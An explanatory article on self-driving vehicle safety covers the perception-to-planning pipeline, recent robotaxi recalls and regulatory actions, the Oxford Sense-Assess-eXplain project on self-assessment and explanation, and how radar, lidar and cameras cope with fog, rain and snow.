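# Self-driving vehicle safety in uncertain road scenes: sensing, self-assessment, explanation and validation against rare events

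## How an automated vehicle perceives, decides and falls back

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Its sensors measure the surroundings, its software works out what is nearby and what to do, and motors turn the steering and apply the brakes. University groups built early versions in the 1980s. Most people now encounter the technology in robotaxis, cars with nobody at the wheel that passengers hail through an app.

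Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates in 15 American cities in late 2026, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, though it stopped driving on freeways in November. Tesla opened a commercial service in Austin on 3 September with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of the Chinese company Baidu, runs without human drivers in Shenzhen and Dubai and was present in 30 cities, including test sites, by October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*.

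### One moment of driving

Suppose a car is travelling down a city street at 40 km/h, about 11 metres a second. A cyclist is riding near the kerb 30 metres ahead, and a delivery van is stopped half in the lane a little beyond the cyclist.

Cameras record colours and shapes. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar does something similar with radio waves, and also measures how fast an object is approaching. The software aligns these measurements in time and space and works out where the car is, often by matching them against a stored map.

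A perception model, usually a neural network trained on labelled recordings, turns the sensor measurements into a list of objects, each with a class, a position, a speed and a confidence score. For example, the list might contain a cyclist 30 metres away moving at 4 metres a second, with confidence 0.94, and a stationary van 45 metres away, with confidence 0.99. In a conventional design, the later stages rely almost entirely on this list. If the cyclist is missing from it, the car will plan as though the cyclist were not there.

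Next comes prediction. The cyclist has to do something about the van, and a prediction model gives each possibility a probability, say 0.8 for swinging out around it and 0.2 for stopping behind it. The planner then draws up candidate paths for the car and scores them. In a simple version the score of a path τ is its expected cost:

J(τ) = Σₖ pₖ · C(τ, sₖ)

Here sₖ is one possible future, pₖ is its probability, and C adds up penalties for coming too close to people, braking hard, breaking rules and losing time. Suppose overtaking the cyclist has a penalty of 1 if the cyclist stops and 100 if the cyclist swings out, while slowing down has a penalty of 5 either way. The expected penalty for overtaking is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.2, so the planner chooses to slow down. It would overtake only if the probability of the cyclist swinging out were below about 4%. A prediction model that badly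 underestimates that probability can therefore lead to a dangerous pass even when every sensor is working and the system has detected the cyclist.

Finally, a controller converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure, and corrects for any drift. The whole cycle runs many times a second, which protects against brief errors but not persistent ones. A detection lost in one cycle often comes back in the next, by which time the car has moved only a metre or so.

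Many developers now merge some or all of these steps. In an end-to-end learned system, one network turns sensor data into a path, and engineers train it as a whole, largely on recordings of human driving. Such a network can use information that a hand-built object list may leave out, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. But when the car does something odd, there may be no object list for engineers to read, which makes it hard to tell whether the network failed to detect the cyclist or wrongly predicted what the cyclist would do. Some designs, also called end-to-end, are trained as a whole but still output detected objects along the way.

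### Who is responsible for watching

Driver assistance and automated driving systems differ in what the human has to do, though their software could be the same. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human must watch the road and stay responsible. An automated driving system does all of the driving within stated conditions, without human supervision.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. The distinction between Levels 2 and 3 matters most here, because a human supervises throughout up to Level 2, while at Level 3 the system drives but may ask a person to take over. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system must drive without relying on a person to take over, within the conditions it is designed for. Level 5, driving anywhere a person could, remains hypothetical.

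Product names are a poor guide to whether the driver must watch the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance, so the driver must still watch the road. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the regulator to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility, describes FSD as a "partial automation system".

### Operating conditions and fallback

The operational design domain of a system is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developers designed it. Its limits include geographic area and type of road. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*) and extended its Los Angeles zone down the coast as far as Torrance. Before the November halt, it drove on freeways only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los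 Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Geographic borders like these are easy to enforce because the car can track its position on a map. Weather limits are harder to enforce because conditions can change during a trip. If fog thickens halfway through, a rule against driving in thick fog helps only if the car's systems detect the change or someone at the operating company notices it.

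When an automated vehicle cannot go on safely, it needs a fallback, such as handing over to a driver, slowing down, or stopping in a safe place. A Cybercab has no driver's controls, so a passenger cannot take over. Stopping beside a quiet kerb is cautious, but stopping in a live freeway lane may be worse than carrying on. Stopping can cause trouble in town too, and Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stopping at intersections during a power outage. A fallback also needs a trigger, and a system can be in difficulty without any part of it detecting the problem.

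### Three kinds of trouble

Low sun can wash out a camera image, and fog or dust can hide the road ahead. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes of Teslas with FSD in such conditions. FSD's degradation detection software allegedly failed to recognize that visibility had become too poor and to warn the driver. The agency wrote that the drivers "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene. These are still allegations, but they show how poor sensing becomes dangerous when the system can't detect the road and the driver doesn't know to take over.

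A model can also encounter a scene unlike anything in its training data, which engineers call an out-of-distribution input, even when the sensors capture it sharply. A sofa in the road would be one for a detector trained on images without sofas. Freeway closures are a less clear-cut example from real traffic. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gave part of the cause as "failing to recognize the construction zone". That does not establish that such closures were absent from Waymo's training data. The company has presumably recorded many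 cones and signs, so if novelty was to blame, it probably lay in how a particular closure combined them.

A vehicle can also detect a hazard correctly and then respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, and continued at reduced speed. In terms of the cost formula above, it is as if the penalty for driving into the water was large enough to make the car slow down but too small to make it stop. Waymo did not yet have a finished repair, but on the same day it narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely.

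The remedy depends on whether the car failed to recognize a hazard or recognized it and handled it badly. More training images of floodwater would have done little for a car that had already detected the flood. Real cases do not always fit just one category, however. The construction-zone notice listed both a failure of recognition and a handling fault as possible causes, the latter being that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

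### Why rare events matter

A rare event is a situation or crash too infrequent for ordinary test driving to produce in useful numbers. Rare events still need attention because there are many kinds of them and a fleet drives a great deal.

Apollo Go covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, by 杨's account, or roughly 370,000 a day. A fleet of that size meets a situation that occurs once in 100,000 kilometres three or four times a day, while somebody who drives 20,000 kilometres a year meets it once in five years. If situation i occurs λᵢ times per kilometre, a fleet that drives M kilometres a day should expect M × Σλᵢ rare situations daily. For Apollo Go's fleet, 200 kinds of situation that each occur once in a million kilometres would add up to about 74 a day. Any given kind would turn up only about once in three days, so engineers see many rare situations but gather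 examples of each kind slowly.

Most of these situations are familiar to human drivers, who routinely encounter school buses and officers directing traffic. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then set off before the bus had pulled in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Another Waymo car followed the hand signals of an officer directing traffic, but something then briefly obstructed the officer and a collision resulted, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

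Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November in a fleet of 4,488 vehicles. That is roughly one per 16,000 vehicle-days, or one every 45 years or so for a single car. The true rate on freeways must be higher, since many of those cars never used one. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because construction crews were at work in the zones that the cars kept entering.

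Three of the eleven happened on one day and appear to involve the three cars that, in Paoletto's account, entered the same closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, so the driver behind will often notice what the driver in front missed. Cars that run the same software lack this variety, so if one mishandles a scene, the next is likely to mishandle it too.

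### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake and they cannot check everything themselves. A system is trustworthy if it is reliable enough to deserve that reliance. Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance matches how reliable the system is. Because reliability varies with conditions, calibrated trust must vary too. A driver who rightly relaxes a little on a clear, dry road should be more alert when the sun is shining into the cameras.

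People can easily come to trust a vehicle that isn't safe. After an assistance system has handled a thousand commutes without incident, a driver may begin to glance at a phone. Those trips are some evidence of reliability, but they will have included few or no rare events, which are when the driver needs to be watching. The driver's trust therefore grows faster than the system is tested. Partly for this reason, the Oxford Robotics Institute's Sense-Assess-eXplain proposal would base trust on a vehicle's ability to judge and explain its own performance.

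Too little trust in an automated vehicle can also put people at risk. Someone who has seen the widely shared clip of a Waymo car trying to pass police on a freeway may refuse to take one across town and drive instead. That could well be riskier on city streets, because Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark over 271.3 million driverless miles. But the benchmark leaves out freeways, so the same person could still be right to avoid the car on Highway 101.

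## The Sense-Assess-eXplain proposal

*Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)* (2020), a paper for a workshop on automated vehicle safety, sets out a plan for a vehicle that could perceive its surroundings in bad weather, judge how well its own software was working, and explain its actions to people. Matthew Gadd, Daniele De Martini, Paul Newman and Lars Kunze of the Oxford Robotics Institute wrote it with Letizia Marchegiani of Aalborg University in Denmark. They saw the three abilities together as a basis for trust. They already had some radar results, but most of the work they described was still to come.

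The Assuring Autonomy International Programme funded SAX. The programme ran from 2018 to 2023 and studied how to show that robots and autonomous systems are safe. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, and the University of York put £12 million into it (University of York, *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*). In July 2019, SAX became one of five projects to share just over £1.2 million (University of York, *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics*, 2019). That averages about £240,000 a project, which is not much for building and testing a complete automated vehicle.

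### What goes into each strand

The plan has an objective for each word in its name. The vehicle should interpret its surroundings reliably in severe and changing weather (sense), continuously check and improve its own perception and navigation (assess), and tell people "in non-engineering and human terms" what it has seen and how that affected its decisions (explain).

The sensing strand uses the usual data from cameras, lidar and satellite positioning. It adds a radar that scans all the way round the vehicle, microphones in the wheel arches, satellite images, and rain maps from weather services. It uses all this data to estimate where the vehicle is, how it is moving and what kind of ground surrounds it. The unusual sensors let the vehicle drive in more conditions and provide a check on the cameras and lidar.

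The assessment strand combines those measurements with a record of the software's past performance. It predicts how well the vehicle will be able to locate itself and estimates how reliable each perception model's output is. The vehicle then uses whichever sensor has the best record for that place and weather.

Gadd and colleagues wanted causal explanations to draw on both sensing and assessment, because each can supply reasons the other cannot. These explanations state which observed facts led to an action. If a car drives round a lake, sensing can supply the reason because the lake is visible. If the car switches from cameras to radar because its camera software is performing worse, only assessment can supply that reason. But assessment alone could not identify the rain that caused the problem.

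The researchers left navigation and control out of the research and intended to use existing software for them. This is a weakness, because the reason for an action may lie in the planner. An explanation built from sensing and self-assessment could have reported that the Waymo car at the flooded road had detected water and slowed down, but probably not why it kept going. The project's later explanation software did use data on the vehicle's actions, but such data don't necessarily show which alternatives the vehicle rejected or why.

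### A drive in heavy rain

Gadd and colleagues illustrate the plan with an imagined drive. A vehicle goes off-road into an area it has never visited. It downloads satellite images, marks the different surfaces on them, and plans a route over ground it can cross. On the way, it uses radar to correct the map of surfaces far ahead and microphones to correct it close to the vehicle. The vehicle tells its driver that it will take a slightly longer route over gravel because there is water on the direct one.

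Then it starts to rain heavily, and the vehicle's camera-based localisation, its estimate of its own position, gets worse. The microphones pick up a change in the road surface, and a weather service confirms the rain. The vehicle switches from cameras to radar for localisation and slows down.

The vehicle would explain this differently to different people. It would tell the driver that it had slowed "due to the heavy rain and slippery surface conditions", and tell a developer or auditor that it had switched to radar because of "a 5% drop in localisation performance using the camera".

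Both statements could be true, but they are about different actions. The driver's version omits the cameras and the switch. That may be enough for a passenger who only wants to know why the car is going slowly, but someone deciding how closely to watch the road would want to know that the cameras were working poorly. The auditor's version omits the rain, the slippery ground and the change of speed. It also omits the threshold for switching and any measure of how well radar was working at the time, so an auditor could not tell whether switching was the right decision.

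The two together also do not explain why the vehicle slowed down. The ground was slippery, but the vehicle's estimate of its position had also become less certain, and either would be a reason to slow down. An auditor would need to know whether the vehicle would have slowed on dry ground with the same camera trouble.

The 5% is also hard to interpret because Gadd and colleagues do not define the measure. If the typical position error grew by 5%, say from 20 centimetres to 21, changing sensors would be an overreaction. If the share of images the software matched to the right place fell by five percentage points, say from 98% to 93%, the failure rate would have more than tripled.

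A more basic difficulty is how the vehicle would know that its localisation had got worse. In some off-road trials the researchers tracked its true position with a surveyor's laser instrument, but a car in everyday use has no such reference. They planned to predict performance from past experience of the same place, but in their own example the vehicle has never been there before. The vehicle could look for disagreement between camera and radar, but that would not show which was wrong. It could also rely on the confidence of its perception models, but the paper itself warns that standard neural networks are typically overconfident.

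### Claims about users, insurers and regulators

Gadd and colleagues "posit" that human users demand everyday explanations of what the vehicle perceives and intends "as a precursor to trust", and say they "know that commercial insurers will require" them. They cite no survey, interview or policy document for either claim.

The claim about users looks too strong if it means that people will not ride without explanations. Robotaxis already have many paying passengers. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that Kunze co-supervised, noted that displays in automated vehicles sometimes showed what the car perceived and where it planned to go, but did not answer questions such as "why?" or "why not?". If that is still so, many people already ride without such explanations. They may trust the cars more than they should,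 so the claim could be defended as meaning that well-founded trust requires explanations, but asking people what they want would not settle whether that is true.

The project does not seem to have tested the claim for insurers. *2.8 Explainability*, guidance that Omeiza and Kunze wrote for the York programme, includes insurers among the people who need explanations, but Omeiza acknowledges that his research dealt only with passengers.

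The 2020 paper also claims that regulators were "already requiring some form" of explainability. But Omeiza and Kunze found the existing rules too general, with no direct requirements for particular technologies or for the different people who might want an explanation.

### Problems the plan left open

Gadd and colleagues list open issues under each strand, which they say were either pending or outside the scope of their work. The sensing issues include identifying hazards with several kinds of sensor at once, perceiving safely in open environments, and "dealing with the unknown".

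The longer list for assessment includes safety arguments for systems based on machine learning, probabilistic guarantees, and introspection (a system's ability to examine its own workings). It also includes determining how well perception is performing, which is nearly the strand's whole objective.

Under explanation, Sense-Assess-eXplain lists five issues: how to evaluate explanations, metrics and benchmarks for risk and safety, the right levels of detail, the design of the interface, and the role of explanations in regulation. The lack of an agreed way to evaluate explanations matters most for the plan, because without one nobody can tell whether a vehicle has met the third objective. A passenger might find an explanation clear and convincing even though it gives the wrong cause.

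### What the project produced

The planned outputs were a dataset from unusual sensors, a classification of explanations, a method for the vehicle to explain its observations and self-assessments, and a real-world demonstration.

The team's dataset contains 140 hours of driving over more than 3,700 miles, from central London to the Scottish Highlands, according to the University of York's *Increasing trust in autonomous systems through explainability*. They fitted the sensors to a full-size Jaguar Land Rover because the smaller robots they might have taken off-road were unsuitable for city streets. For one week in March they drove it off-road in the Highlands, by day and by night, according to the University of Oxford's *Team from Oxford Robotics Institute collects epic off-road driving data*. In about ten hours of the recordings, an expert driver describes aloud what he sees, what he expects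 to happen and how he responds.

The team also showed that scanning radar can rival cameras and lidar in the main perception tasks, according to the University of York's *Sense-Assess-Explain (SAX)*. For the assessment strand, they trained an image model to mark regions outside the classes it was trained to recognise, as Gadd describes in *2.6 – Handling change during operation*. In one of their user studies, people's trust in automated vehicles fell, apparently because some scenarios included collisions.

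Omeiza and Kunze also supplied the classification of explanations. They sort the people who might want an explanation into three classes: end users, such as passengers and pedestrians; developers and technicians; and regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. These classes cover eleven roles, whereas the imagined drive had only a driver and a technical reader.

The method for explaining the vehicle's self-assessment is harder to find. Omeiza developed software that explained collision risks and driving actions such as stopping and changing lanes. The auditor's explanation in the rain was about localisation, and Omeiza and Kunze wrote that there seemed to be "limited work on explainability in this area". They suggested that a vehicle could continuously send its position errors to an operations centre and raise an alarm when these grew too large, which would require the vehicle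 to be able to measure the errors.

### No demonstration of the full loop

The project does not appear to have published a test of the whole plan on one vehicle. No available report describes a car that detected bad weather, recognised that its camera localisation was failing, switched to radar and correctly explained the switch, with performance measurements for each step.

Work on the separate parts fell some way short of this. The best evidence for the switch comes from *OORD* (Gadd, De Martini and colleagues, 2024), which compared the two sensors on a snowy Highland track after dark. The camera system recognised about 15% of places at the first attempt and the radar system more than 95%. This is a good reason to carry radar, but *OORD* compared the sensors using recordings, so no vehicle had to decide when to switch.

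Work on explanation remained at a similar stage. Omeiza and Kunze were still developing methods for generating explanations during a drive, and intended to demonstrate them on recorded datasets. Omeiza tested his software on recordings and in a driving simulator, and describes his framework for a complete explainable vehicle as conceptual. A figure in his thesis is titled "Automated commentary driving at Goodwood", which suggests that the team showed some version of the software in public, but his summary of results covers only the recordings and the simulator.

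A human drove the car in the London recordings, so the software was in effect explaining a person's choices. Omeiza acknowledges this but argues that the methods should transfer to automated driving, because developers train many automated driving models on data from human drivers. This argument is reasonable for the readability of explanations but less convincing for their faithfulness, meaning whether they name what produced the decision, because nobody can check the software's account against the driver's reasoning. Omeiza says he cannot guarantee faithfulness.

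Good results for each part would not show that the whole loop works. Suppose assessment catches 90% of camera failures, radar works in 90% of cases, and the explanation gives the right cause in 90% of cases. If the errors are independent, the whole sequence succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. But heavy rain could affect several parts at once, so the errors may well not be independent, and only a test of the complete system would reveal that.

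Another project from the 2019 funding round, Safe-SCAD, did integrate its components, but only as a proof of concept. The team studied how a car can safely hand control back to a driver, and tested the combined system in a simulator at the University of Virginia, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe-SCAD demonstrator project final report*.

### Later use of the work

The York programme funded 26 demonstrator projects at a cost of more than £5.5 million, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy has since taken over its work, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. After SAX, Kunze joined a European Commission expert group on explainability in automated driving. He also led a follow-on project, RAILS (Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems), which extended the research to ships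 and drones.

Later papers by members of the Oxford group use the recordings more than the plan for an integrated vehicle. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) uses 491 sequences from the London drives to test a language model that explains driving. The explanations in that dataset use only 34 different words, so they cover a small part of what a driver might need to say. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) uses images from London, the New Forest and the Highlands as a benchmark. The three places are progressively less like Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled city images, so researchers can train a model on city streets and measure how well it estimates its own uncertainty as the scenery becomes less familiar.

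## Sensing when cameras and lidar fail

The Oxford plan describes a hypothetical car that switches from cameras to radar in heavy rain. The switch helps only if rain degrades radar less than cameras, which depends on what each sensor measures and at what wavelength.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records how much light reaches each pixel. The image shows colour, texture and writing, so cameras are the best sensors for reading a sign or telling a police officer from a passer-by. But a single camera does not measure distance or speed, so software infers them from clues such as apparent size. In *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026) warn that in unfamiliar conditions this software can produce wrong estimates with high confidence and no outward sign of error. A camera can also miss a lit traffic light, because LED lamps flicker too fast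 for the eye to see and may be dark during a short exposure.

Lidar measures the distance to an object as R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the time a pulse takes to reach the object and return. An echo after 400 nanoseconds therefore comes from 60 metres away. Lidar captures precise shapes by day or night, but not colour. Microphones pick up sirens and tyre noise and are unaffected by fog and darkness, but tyre noise reveals only the surface already under the wheels.

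Bad conditions affect the three main sensors quite differently:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar (77 GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Droplets scatter the pulse, partly back into the receiver | Almost no effect |
| Heavy rain | Drops blur the lens and the view | Echoes weaken and drops create false points | Echoes weaken somewhat, with clutter at short range |
| Snow | Snow hides markings and sticks to the lens | Flakes create false points | Little effect, unless wet snow packs onto the cover |
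| Dust | Dust hides what is behind it | Dust hides what is behind it | Little effect |
| Low sun | Glare washes out the image | Sunlight adds background noise | No effect |
| Darkness | Little is visible beyond the headlights | No effect | No effect |

### Why fog stops lidar but hardly affects radar

Wavelength is a wave's speed divided by its frequency. For 77 GHz radar this is 3 × 10⁸ / (77 × 10⁹) metres, or about 4 millimetres. Most car lidars use a wavelength of 905 nanometres and others use 1,550 nanometres, so lidar wavelengths are roughly 1 micrometre.

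A typical fog droplet is about 10 micrometres across, which is ten times the wavelength of lidar light, and a droplet of that relative size scatters light strongly. But the droplet is only about 1/400 of the radar's wavelength. For particles much smaller than the wavelength, the fraction of the wave they scatter falls with the fourth power of their size relative to the wavelength, so fog scatters almost none of the radar signal. The water absorbs a little of the signal, but the loss is small over a few hundred metres.

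Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the power that returns from distance R is proportional to exp(−2ζR), where ζ measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of a beam survives. A pulse that reflects off a car at that distance therefore returns with 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of the strength it would have had in clear air. At twice that distance, about six millionths of the clear-air strength remains. Droplets near the sensor also send back echoes that can look like objects. Fog harms lidar more than rain or snow does, according to the review *The Perception System of Intelligent Ground Vehicles in All Weather Conditions*.

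Researchers disagree about which lidar wavelength works better in fog and wet conditions. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that 1,550 nanometres is less sensitive to fog, while *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* describes tests in which 905 nanometres performed much better in wet conditions. This may be partly because the two comparisons hold different things constant. Water absorbs more light at 1,550 nanometres, but eye-safety rules allow a much stronger beam at that wavelength, so a complete 1,550-nanometre sensor could still have a longer range.

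Radar's advantage is smaller in rain. Raindrops can reach 6 millimetres across, according to *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions*, which is larger than the radar's wavelength. They scatter radar waves, and the resulting clutter can cause false alarms or hide real objects. The claim in *Keep off the Grass*, an Oxford radar study (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2020), that radar systems "maintain full performance regardless of environmental conditions" is therefore too strong.

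### How radar measures distance

The Oxford team's radar transmits continuously instead of sending separate pulses. Its frequency rises steadily by an amount B over a time T, and then the sweep starts again. Engineers call this frequency-modulated continuous-wave radar. An echo from an object at distance R returns after a delay of 2R/c, and by then the transmitted frequency has risen by

f = (B/T) × (2R/c)

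The receiver mixes the outgoing and returning waves, which produces a signal at this difference, the beat frequency. Rearranging the equation gives the distance:

R = c T f / (2B)

Suppose a sweep covers 1 GHz in 50 microseconds. The echo from a car 75 metres away takes half a microsecond to return. In that time the transmitted frequency rises by 10 MHz, so a beat frequency of 10 MHz corresponds to a distance of 75 metres. Several objects produce several beat frequencies at once, and software separates them with a Fourier transform.

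Two beat frequencies are distinguishable only if they drift apart by about a full cycle during the sweep, which means that they must differ by at least 1/T. Putting f = 1/T into the distance formula gives the smallest separation at which the radar can tell two objects apart:

ΔR = c / (2B)

The sweep time cancels out, so range resolution depends only on the width of the sweep. A 1 GHz sweep gives a resolution of 3 × 10⁸ / (2 × 10⁹) metres, or 15 centimetres. *The Oxford Radar RobotCar Dataset* (Barnes, Gadd and colleagues, 2019) lists a "range resolution" of 4.38 centimetres for a radar that operates between 76 and 77 GHz. A resolution that fine would take a sweep of about 3.4 GHz, so the figure is presumably the spacing between samples.

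Motion also shifts the frequency of an echo. Many car radars use this shift to measure speed by comparing echoes over a series of sweeps. The smallest difference in speed they can resolve is the wavelength divided by twice the measuring time, or about 0.1 metres a second over 20 milliseconds. The Oxford radar does not measure speed this way.

### The costs of radar

Radar measures distance far more precisely than direction. The Oxford radar's beam is 1.8 degrees wide, so at 100 metres it is about 3 metres across, roughly the width of a traffic lane. Two cyclists riding side by side at that distance can merge into one blob.

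Radar can also produce ghost returns. If a wave bounces off a parked van on its way to and from a pedestrian, the radar measures the longer path and may place a second pedestrian where nobody is standing. Kaul, De Martini and colleagues (2020) explain in *RSS-Net* that radar scans also contain speckle, a random graininess, and flatten the scene into two dimensions.

A rotating radar also scans slowly. The Oxford one rotates four times a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres during each rotation, so the beginning and end of a scan do not line up. The size of this distortion depends on how the vehicle is moving, and Vivet, Checchin and Chapuis (2013), in *Localization and Mapping Using Only a Rotating FMCW Radar Sensor*, used it to estimate a vehicle's speed and rate of turn.

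Newer "4D" radars measure height and speed as well as distance and direction. One made by Continental reportedly resolves about 1 degree horizontally and 2 degrees vertically, at ranges up to about 300 metres. That is a big improvement, but at 300 metres, 1 degree still spans more than 5 metres.

### Finding a place by radar

Much of the Oxford group's radar research used recordings from January 2019, when Barnes and colleagues drove a Nissan Leaf around central Oxford 32 times. They covered 280 kilometres and collected about 240,000 radar scans, along with camera and lidar data.

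In *Kidnapped Radar*, Săftescu, Gadd and colleagues (2020) tested whether a car could work out where it was from a single radar scan. They trained a neural network to turn each scan into a list of numbers that stays nearly the same whichever way the car is facing. The software then looks for the closest match on a map made from an earlier drive.

The researchers compared 27 drives of about 9 kilometres each with one map. The closest match was correct, meaning within 25 metres, 90.8% of the time. But the network had trained on some of those streets. A summary score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.75 to 0.52 on streets it had not trained on, which included stretches driven in the opposite direction.

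A wrong match can put the car on a different street. *kRadar++* (De Martini, Gadd and Newman, 2020) adds a second step to catch such errors. The system takes the five closest matches and compares the distances between landmarks in each with those in the new scan. The distances should agree if both scans show the same place. If none of the five passes this check, the system reports no position.

The test covered 25 drives over a month, on streets kept out of training. In 24 of the drives, every position the system reported was correct to within 25 metres, and in the other about 99% were. Without the second step, some errors were hundreds of metres or more. The system sometimes reported no position, and on the drives used for tuning it recognised about 75% of places. The test could not show whether radar can keep a car in its lane, because the reference positions were off by about 10 metres.

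These studies provide limited evidence about bad weather. Barnes and colleagues list rain and fog among their conditions, but the survey *Radar Odometry for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2023) describes their dataset as having too little snow and fog. Gadd and colleagues later compared radar datasets in *OORD* and marked this one as lacking poor weather. The early results show that radar can recognise places over a month of ordinary winter driving, but the claim that it could also do so in a blizzard was mostly an inference from physics.

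*OORD* was the group's attempt to fill this gap. In November 2021 the team made 11 drives, totalling about 154 kilometres, on four routes in the Scottish Highlands. Some drives were in heavy snow, and on some, snow or dirt stuck to the camera lens.

Part of radar's large lead over the camera on the snowy track after dark came from the software. The radar scans went through a method designed for radar, while the camera images went through AlexNet, an old image network not specialised for recognising places. In a fairer comparison on the same track, AlexNet recognised 65% of places from radar scans and about 15% from camera images, so radar still led by a wide margin. On a different route in daylight, AlexNet recognised about 75% of places from radar and under 80% from camera images, so the two sensors may have been about equal there.

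Radar was less reliable on a long route beside two lochs. A network that had recognised 97% of places on the snowy track recognised only 5% here, although the best method reached 86%. The two drives went in opposite directions and overlapped for only part of the way. Gadd and colleagues suspect that the water also contributed, because it left half of many scans with few distinctive features.

### Teaching a network to read radar

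A car needs to know what is around it as well as where it is. To work this out from radar, a network has to label each part of a scan as a car, a person, a building and so on, and it has to be trained on labelled examples. Even experts find radar scans hard to label by hand, so the Oxford group used other sensors to produce the labels. This is a form of weak supervision, which means training on labels that are easy to produce but imperfect.

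In RSS-Net, Kaul and colleagues labelled objects in camera images with an existing model, used lidar to find their distance, and transferred the labels to the radar scans. This gave them 6,246 training scans with seven classes, including empty space. Because a pedestrian and a pole can look identical in a single scan, the network took three consecutive scans as input so that it could use movement to tell them apart.

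The network did best on large objects such as buildings and vehicles. It still confused pedestrians with poles and did very poorly on bicycles, many of which were parked against walls or packed into racks. Some of its apparent mistakes were labeling errors, so it probably performed a little better than it scored.

Williams and colleagues used sound to label radar scans for training. They fitted microphones near the front wheels of a small robot and trained a network to distinguish grass, gravel and asphalt from half-second clips, which it did with 99.4% accuracy. The network then labelled the ground the robot crossed as it drove round an Oxford park, and the researchers drew the labelled track onto the radar scans. A second network learned from these scans to find gravel paths using radar alone, including paths the robot had never driven on.

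They report that it classified 98.8% of pixels correctly on 25 hand-labelled scans. But the overlap between the predicted and real paths, divided by the total area covered by either, was only 39.8%. Together these figures imply that paths filled at most about 2% of the pixels, so a network that found no paths would have classified at least 98% correctly. The overlap is therefore more informative. A camera system in a different study achieved an overlap of 54.1%.

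All this training assumes that a radar scan looks much the same in bad weather as in good. The camera and lidar in RSS-Net can only provide training labels when they are working, so most of the labels have to come from clear conditions. The assumption is physically reasonable for fog but less safe for heavy rain.

### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one account of the scene. Early fusion combines nearly raw data, which keeps the most information but requires precise alignment. If a camera and a lidar are misaligned by 1 degree, the positions they give for an object 100 metres away differ by 1.75 metres. Late fusion detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then merges the lists. It tolerates misalignment better, but it may miss an object that leaves a faint trace in two sensors if neither trace is strong enough to count as a detection.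 Many current systems work between these extremes, turning each sensor's data into learned features and placing them on a shared overhead grid.

A simple form of sensor fusion weights each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose lidar puts a stopped car at 40 metres with an error of 0.1 metres, and a camera puts it at 44 metres with an error of 2 metres. The weights are 100 and 0.25, so the combined estimate is 40.01 metres. This works well in clear air. But if fog produces a false lidar echo at 10 metres and the software still uses an error of 0.1 metres, the estimate becomes 10.1 metres and the car may brake hard unnecessarily.

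A consistency check would catch this, because a gap of 34 metres is about 17 times what the stated errors would explain. Comparing two sensors cannot show which is wrong, but if radar measures 43 metres, the lidar is probably wrong. Iqbal and colleagues recommend extending this kind of test from satellite navigation, where receivers already use extra satellites to find and exclude a faulty signal.

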